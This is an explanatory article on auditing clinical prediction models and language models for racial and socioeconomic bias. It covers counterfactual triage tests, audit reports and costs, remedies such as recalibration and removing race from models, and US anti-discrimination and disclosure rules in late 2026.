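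Aljohani and colleagues classed race, language, insurance, income and housing as details that shouldn't change triage unless they affect the severity of the illness or the available history. They classed others, such as recent hospitalisation or danger at home, as possibly relevant. Their prompt told the models to ignore all these details unless they changed the clinical urgency. Stating that a child had stable housing still made Qwen2.5-7B's rating less urgent in 18% of cases and more urgent in 1%. For unstable housing, the rating became less urgent in 3% and more urgent in 16%. The changes hardly differed between stating that a child was white and stating that the child was Black. This model apparently responded much more to housing than to race, but the study changed the two separately, so it can't show whether housing mattered more for Black children.

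A model could also pass such a test by ignoring everything the auditor adds, so the researchers also added symptoms that should change the answer. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained on triage cases changed its answer for only about 5% of the added background details, but rated every case as more urgent when they added that the child was having a seizure. It is best to decide which details may change which recommendations before running the models, since almost any result can seem clinically reasonable afterwards.

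### From a changed word to real patients

Changing a word avoids the dispute about whether race can be a cause, because the auditor doesn't have to imagine a different person. But it shows only how the model responds to that word. In several of these experiments, models gave Black patients more urgent care or higher priority than otherwise identical white patients. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for extra help. The models' response to the word "Black" can't explain that disparity, and removing the word from their instructions wouldn't fix it.

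A model that gives the same answers to otherwise identical cases can still miss more illness among Black patients if their notes contain less information. Auditors have to test the model on patient records to find that gap. The experiment also doesn't explain why a model responds to a word. Gandhi and Balas couldn't tell whether GPT-5's preferences came from its original training data, later training to make it behave well, or its interpretation of the prompt.

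Real notes also contain cues to race and poverty that are harder to isolate, such as a name, an address, a quotation in dialect or a remark that the patient "refuses" treatment. Young and Matthews cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A model whose answers are unaffected by the word "Black" may therefore still be affected by a name or a way of speaking. Auditors can also test these cues, but the more realistic a cue is, the harder it is to change without changing the medical facts. A missed appointment may suggest that a patient has no transport, but it also means that nobody examined the patient that day, which could be a good clinical reason for the model's answer to change.

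## Reporting the result and choosing a remedy

An audit usually gives a hospital several partial explanations of a gap, and others that the auditors couldn't test. The report has to distinguish the tested explanations from the untested ones because the remedy depends on the cause.

### What the report should state

The table shows a completed report for an invented audit of the readmission model whose gap in missed readmissions fell from 12 points to 2 when the hospital corrected its labels and completed its records.

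| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Does the model miss more readmissions among Black patients than among white patients at the cutoff nurses use, and why? |
| The causal assumptions | Race affects readmission through income, housing, care and discrimination, so the auditors treat income and housing as mediators. |
| The source of each social measure | Insurance comes from the admission record, deprivation from the patient's census tract, and transport from a questionnaire that 60% of patients answered. |
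| Cell sizes and detectable gaps | There were 300 readmitted patients of each race, enough to detect a gap of 10 points at a 30% miss rate. Only 30 of each race were uninsured, enough to detect 33 points. |
| Explanations tested | The label missed readmissions to other hospitals, and some records were incomplete. Correcting both cut the gap to 2 points. |
| Explanations left open | Lack of transport may contribute, but 40% of patients didn't answer the question. |

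If a report states its assumptions, readers who disagree with one can work out how the result would change. In the Australian intensive care data, for example, treating neighbourhood as a mediator instead of a confounder would have increased the estimated disadvantage of Indigenous patients.

The auditors should also explain why they chose these groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% grouped patients by demographic attributes such as sex and race, and 19% by socioeconomic ones such as insurance or income. They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care. The interviews identified 11 groups at risk of unfair treatment, most of them defined by social or clinical circumstances.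 Interviews like these can identify groups of patients that nobody had thought to look for in the records.

Advice differs on which performance measures to report. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, set out 31 principles and recommendations from a panel of 14 experts. They ask developers to report performance for each racial or ethnic group, or to justify leaving it out. They prefer AUC and calibration to error rates, which depend on how common the outcome is. But a hospital that acts on a model's flags still needs to know which patients it misses, so it makes sense to report error rates too, alongside each group's outcome rate.

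### What an audit costs

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) recorded the work an audit took at Stanford. They examined two models that predict death within a year, one sold by the records company Epic and one built at Stanford. Doctors wanted to use them to choose patients for advance care planning, which means discussing the care a patient would want near the end of life. Because waiting to see who died would have taken too long, the auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year (two years in primary care), and used the answer as the label.

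The audits took an average of 115 person-hours in each of three settings (primary care, inpatient oncology and hospital medicine), for a total of 344 hours. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours per setting. Where the team had to ask colleagues for labels, it spent about 24 hours on the requests and another 24 organising gifts of chocolate for those colleagues. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours per setting, because it would not need the 40 hours they spent rewriting code and slides. The audits took eight to ten months from start to finish, partly because people had other work. They compared patients only by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and collecting and linking social data would have taken more time.

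In a survey about barriers to routine audits, clinicians and programme staff named poor demographic data in eight of ten responses, poor data in general in six, and lack of access to data in five. They said in all ten that results by subgroup would affect the decision to use a model. The survey is weak evidence of what other hospitals would do, because the respondents appear to have been nine of the paper's own authors, one of whom answered twice. When the team linked labels to predictions and patient details, it also lost about a quarter of them for the Epic model and 45% for Stanford's in the two hospital settings.

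A report should print counts as well as percentages, as one of their findings shows. In oncology, the Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 cases in which the doctor wouldn't have been surprised by the patient's death. Among Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other", it flagged none of the 13 such cases. Bootstrapping gave this 0% rate a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, because resampling 13 missed cases can only produce more missed cases. An exact method gives an interval from 0% to 25%. The difference between this group and everyone else, for whom the model flagged 28 of 92 cases, has a *p*-value of about 0.02 before any correction for the many other subgroups tested.

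Even if the difference is real, the cause could be that the model underestimates these men's risk or that the two oncologists who supplied the labels overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but accept that they can't be certain without a more objective label.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures the wrong thing or misses cases | Retrain the model on a better label | Whether the new label is less complete for one group |
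| Records are incomplete, or a device misreads some patients | Complete the records or replace the device | Whether the model uses the affected entries |
| The model lacks information, or its developers had too few patients of this kind | Collect new inputs or more patients | Whether the new data improve predictions for patients kept out of training |
| The same score goes with different risks | Recalibrate | Whether the label is sound |
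| The scores are sound, but the cutoff does some patients more harm than good | Change the cutoff | How many extra false alarms or missed cases would follow |
| A social barrier makes patients ill or keeps them from care | Offer a service | Whether the service has worked in a trial |

The order matters because some repairs depend on others. A hospital should correct its labels before it recalibrates a model, because recalibration adjusts predictions to match the recorded outcomes. Suppose a model predicts an average readmission risk of 20% for a group, but 30% of its members are readmitted. A simple recalibration multiplies the odds of every prediction for that group by (0.3/0.7)/(0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 16%, and one of 40% becomes 53%. But if the hospital's records missed a third of the group's readmissions, a model that correctly predicted an average of 30%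 would appear to overestimate risk, and recalibration would lower that average to 20%.

Recalibration also leaves the ranking of patients within a group unchanged, so it can't help if the model is bad at separating ill patients from healthy ones. A lower cutoff for one group would catch more of its cases, but with many more false alarms, as in the first section's example. If the groups are racial, some patients with the same risk would also receive different care because of their race. A hospital can avoid this by moving the cutoff for everyone.

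### Correcting a model for intersectional subgroups

A model corrected for race and gender separately may still be wrong for a combination of the two, such as Asian men. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting for combinations works better. Its models predicted which emergency patients would be admitted, using 160,016 visits from the MIMIC-IV dataset and 22,222 from Boston Children's Hospital.

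One of their two methods, multicalibration, adjusts the predictions of a finished model:

1. Divide each subgroup's patients into bands by predicted risk.
2. In each band, compare the average prediction with the share of patients admitted.
3. If the two differ by more than 1 percentage point, shift the predictions.
4. Repeat until no band is off by more than that, ignoring bands with less than 0.1% of all patients.

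The other method trains the model to keep the highest false-negative rate in any subgroup low without losing much overall accuracy.

| Average across intersectional subgroups | No correction | Each attribute separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, MIMIC-IV | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False-negative rate, MIMIC-IV | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

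Correcting for combinations gave the best results, and AUC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models. But the extra benefit was small, since a fall in the false-negative rate from 13.2% to 12.5% means catching seven more of every 1,000 admissions. Most of the differences were highly significant, but the tests compared 100 random splits of the same visits. They show that the result is stable in these two hospitals but provide little evidence that it would hold elsewhere.

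The larger problem is that the label, hospital admission, may reflect doctors' mistakes. In the MIMIC-IV data, 39% of white patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. Differences in age and illness may explain much of this gap. But if doctors sent some Black patients home who should have stayed, better calibration would only make the model better at predicting that mistake. Lett and colleagues corrected for race, ethnicity and gender, so it is also unclear whether the method would work as well for race combined with insurance or housing.

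### Testing whether social help works

Social explanations are attractive partly because a hospital can act on them. If patients have trouble reaching care, as Yang and colleagues suspected in Boston, the hospital can pay for rides.

Offering patients free rides may not reduce missed appointments. In *Association of Rideshare-Based Transportation Services and Missed Primary Care Appointments*, Chaiyachati and colleagues (2018) report a trial with 786 Medicaid patients in West Philadelphia. They offered rides according to the day of the appointment rather than randomising individual patients. Patients missed 36.5% of appointments with the offer and 36.7% without it. With this many patients, the result is compatible with an increase or decrease of up to about 7 percentage points.

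Most patients who were offered a ride didn't take one, so the trial is better evidence of the effect of offering rides than of the effect of using them. The researchers also offered rides to Medicaid patients in general, many of whom may have had another way to get there. A hospital that asked patients about transport first might get a better result. The trial measured missed appointments, not readmissions, so it doesn't directly test the explanation for the Boston gap, but it does show that an obvious remedy for a plausible barrier can fail.

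Later trials of broader help have had mixed results. In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomised 800 patients in Camden, New Jersey, who had been hospitalised repeatedly. They offered half of them support from a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers after discharge. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients offered support were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. Hospital use fell in both groups, so the programme would have appeared to work if the trial had had no control group.

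In *Effect of Social Needs Case Management on Hospital Use Among Adult Medicaid Beneficiaries*, Brown, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) randomised about 58,000 people in Contra Costa County, California, and found that the group offered case management had about 11% fewer hospital admissions. The Camden trial was too small to rule out an improvement of about 6 percentage points, so the two results may be compatible. Neither trial's main result is about racial gaps, and a service could help everyone equally and leave a gap unchanged.

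A service that works can also make the model look worse. In the first section's example, the hospital flagged 50 patients in group A, of whom 30 were readmitted. If help at home kept 10 of those 30 out of hospital, their flags would count as false alarms. The group's false-positive rate would rise from 20 of 65 (31%) to 30 of 75 (40%), although its patients were better off. The hospital should judge the service by comparing readmissions among patients who were offered help with readmissions among similar patients who weren't.

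### Whether a social explanation excuses a racial gap

Suppose an audit finds that the model makes the same errors for Black and white patients in the same circumstances, and that the whole gap in errors arises because more Black patients live in deprived areas. A developer could reasonably say that the model isn't responding to race and that neither the developer nor the hospital can change where people live. This argument does count against some remedies, such as recalibrating by race, which would do nothing for white patients in deprived areas who are subject to the same errors.

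The opposing argument is that the errors still affect the patients, and that racism helped determine who lives in deprived areas. The hospital also chooses what to do with the model's output. Ladin and colleagues adopt the principle that algorithms should neither worsen existing disparities nor ignore them.

The second argument is stronger on whether to act, because improving the model for deprived areas can narrow the gap even when it is due entirely to composition. Even if social conditions explain the gap and the model does not respond to race, it can still work badly for many of the hospital's Black patients.

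### Whether to remove race from the model

If social conditions explain a racial gap, a model may no longer seem to need race. The best-known example of removing race is the formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Older versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same result, so their kidneys appeared healthier. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this delayed their access to transplants for years. A 2021 version leaves race out, but *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

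The change has spread to other tools. The trade magazine *For The Record* describes a study that found 48 clinical calculators that used race as an input, only seven of which had been revised to exclude it. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools.

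Supporters of removal argue that race is a poor substitute for the factors that actually affect health. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that racial categories correlate poorly with genetic ancestry, and warns that using them may reinforce the false belief that race is biological. DiMe's *De-implementing racial bias in healthcare* recommends using relevant social and clinical factors instead. The unstable housing example in the first section supports this, since adding housing to the model gave each patient the right risk and adding race did not.

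The argument for keeping race is that hospitals often lack such data. Ladin and colleagues give the example of people with prediabetes, among whom Black patients are about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes. In data on more than a million people, a model without race underestimated Black patients' risk, and adding race corrected this. Missed diagnoses probably don't explain the difference, because doctors tend to underdiagnose disadvantaged groups, which would make the recorded gap too small.

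Ladin and colleagues also state that if a lifestyle programme took the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would make up 31% of participants without race in the model and 51% with it. The second figure is hard to believe because it would require nearly every Black patient to be in the top quarter. Just over half of that quarter is about 13% of all patients, which is roughly Black people's share of the US population. The figures make more sense as the shares of Black patients who would get a place. Either way, including race would give Black patients more access to help, whereas in the kidney formula it gave them less.

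The panel therefore didn't recommend removing race from every model. Its advice depends on how a hospital uses the prediction:

- When a doctor and patient use it to choose a treatment, the patient mainly needs an accurate risk. Race may be included if it adds information that other available variables don't, if its effect is statistically robust, and if it could change some patients' decisions.
- When a hospital uses it to ration something scarce, the main consideration should be whether including race reduces disparities.

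The panel generally objected to using race and wanted to limit its use to cases where leaving it out would harm people of colour. It also acknowledged research in which including race made predictions clearly more accurate but improved decisions only modestly, so a model without race may often be preferable. The panel was considering US conditions and expected its advice to apply less well elsewhere.

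A social explanation for a racial disparity isn't enough to choose a remedy unless the hospital has the social data to put in the model. An auditor can fit the model with those data and without race, then check calibration in each racial group. If patients with the same score have the same risk whatever their race, the hospital can drop race with little loss of accuracy. Ladin and colleagues regret that not all developers who removed race from their equations published this check.

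### US rules in December 2026

Two sets of federal rules are relevant to these audits. The first is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the 2024 implementing rule, available from GovInfo, covers patient care decision support tools. These include paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

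Under § 92.210, hospitals and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use race or another protected attribute as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. These last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include § 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology points to changed priorities, a reorganised department and the removal of online guidance.

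Income, housing and insurance aren't protected attributes under Section 1557, so a gap between rich and poor patients doesn't by itself violate the rule. The duty to search for tools also has limits. A search for tools that use race as an input would have missed the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which didn't use race, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

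The second set of rules requires disclosure, and the government is about to repeal much of it. Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with federally certified records software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these include whether the tool uses specific demographic data and whether it uses data on social determinants of health. An auditor could therefore learn from the vendor whether a model used race or housing.

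ONC, the federal office for health information technology, finalised a rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. The rule removes the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports the removal of the source attributes, which it calls "model cards". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes ONC's earlier proposal to eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule eliminates only 14 but still removes the model cards.

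ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the official text, sets the rule to take effect 60 days after publication, which was scheduled for 28 October. Most of the rule therefore takes effect on 27 December 2026, and some amendments follow on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirement is still formally in force in early December, so a hospital can ask for the source attributes now and keep a copy.

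After that, hospitals will have to rely more on their contracts with vendors. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides sample contract clauses, a pre-purchase checklist, and criteria for deciding whether to keep race as an input. A hospital could make a purchase conditional on the vendor disclosing whether the model uses race or social data and agreeing to let the hospital test it on local patients.
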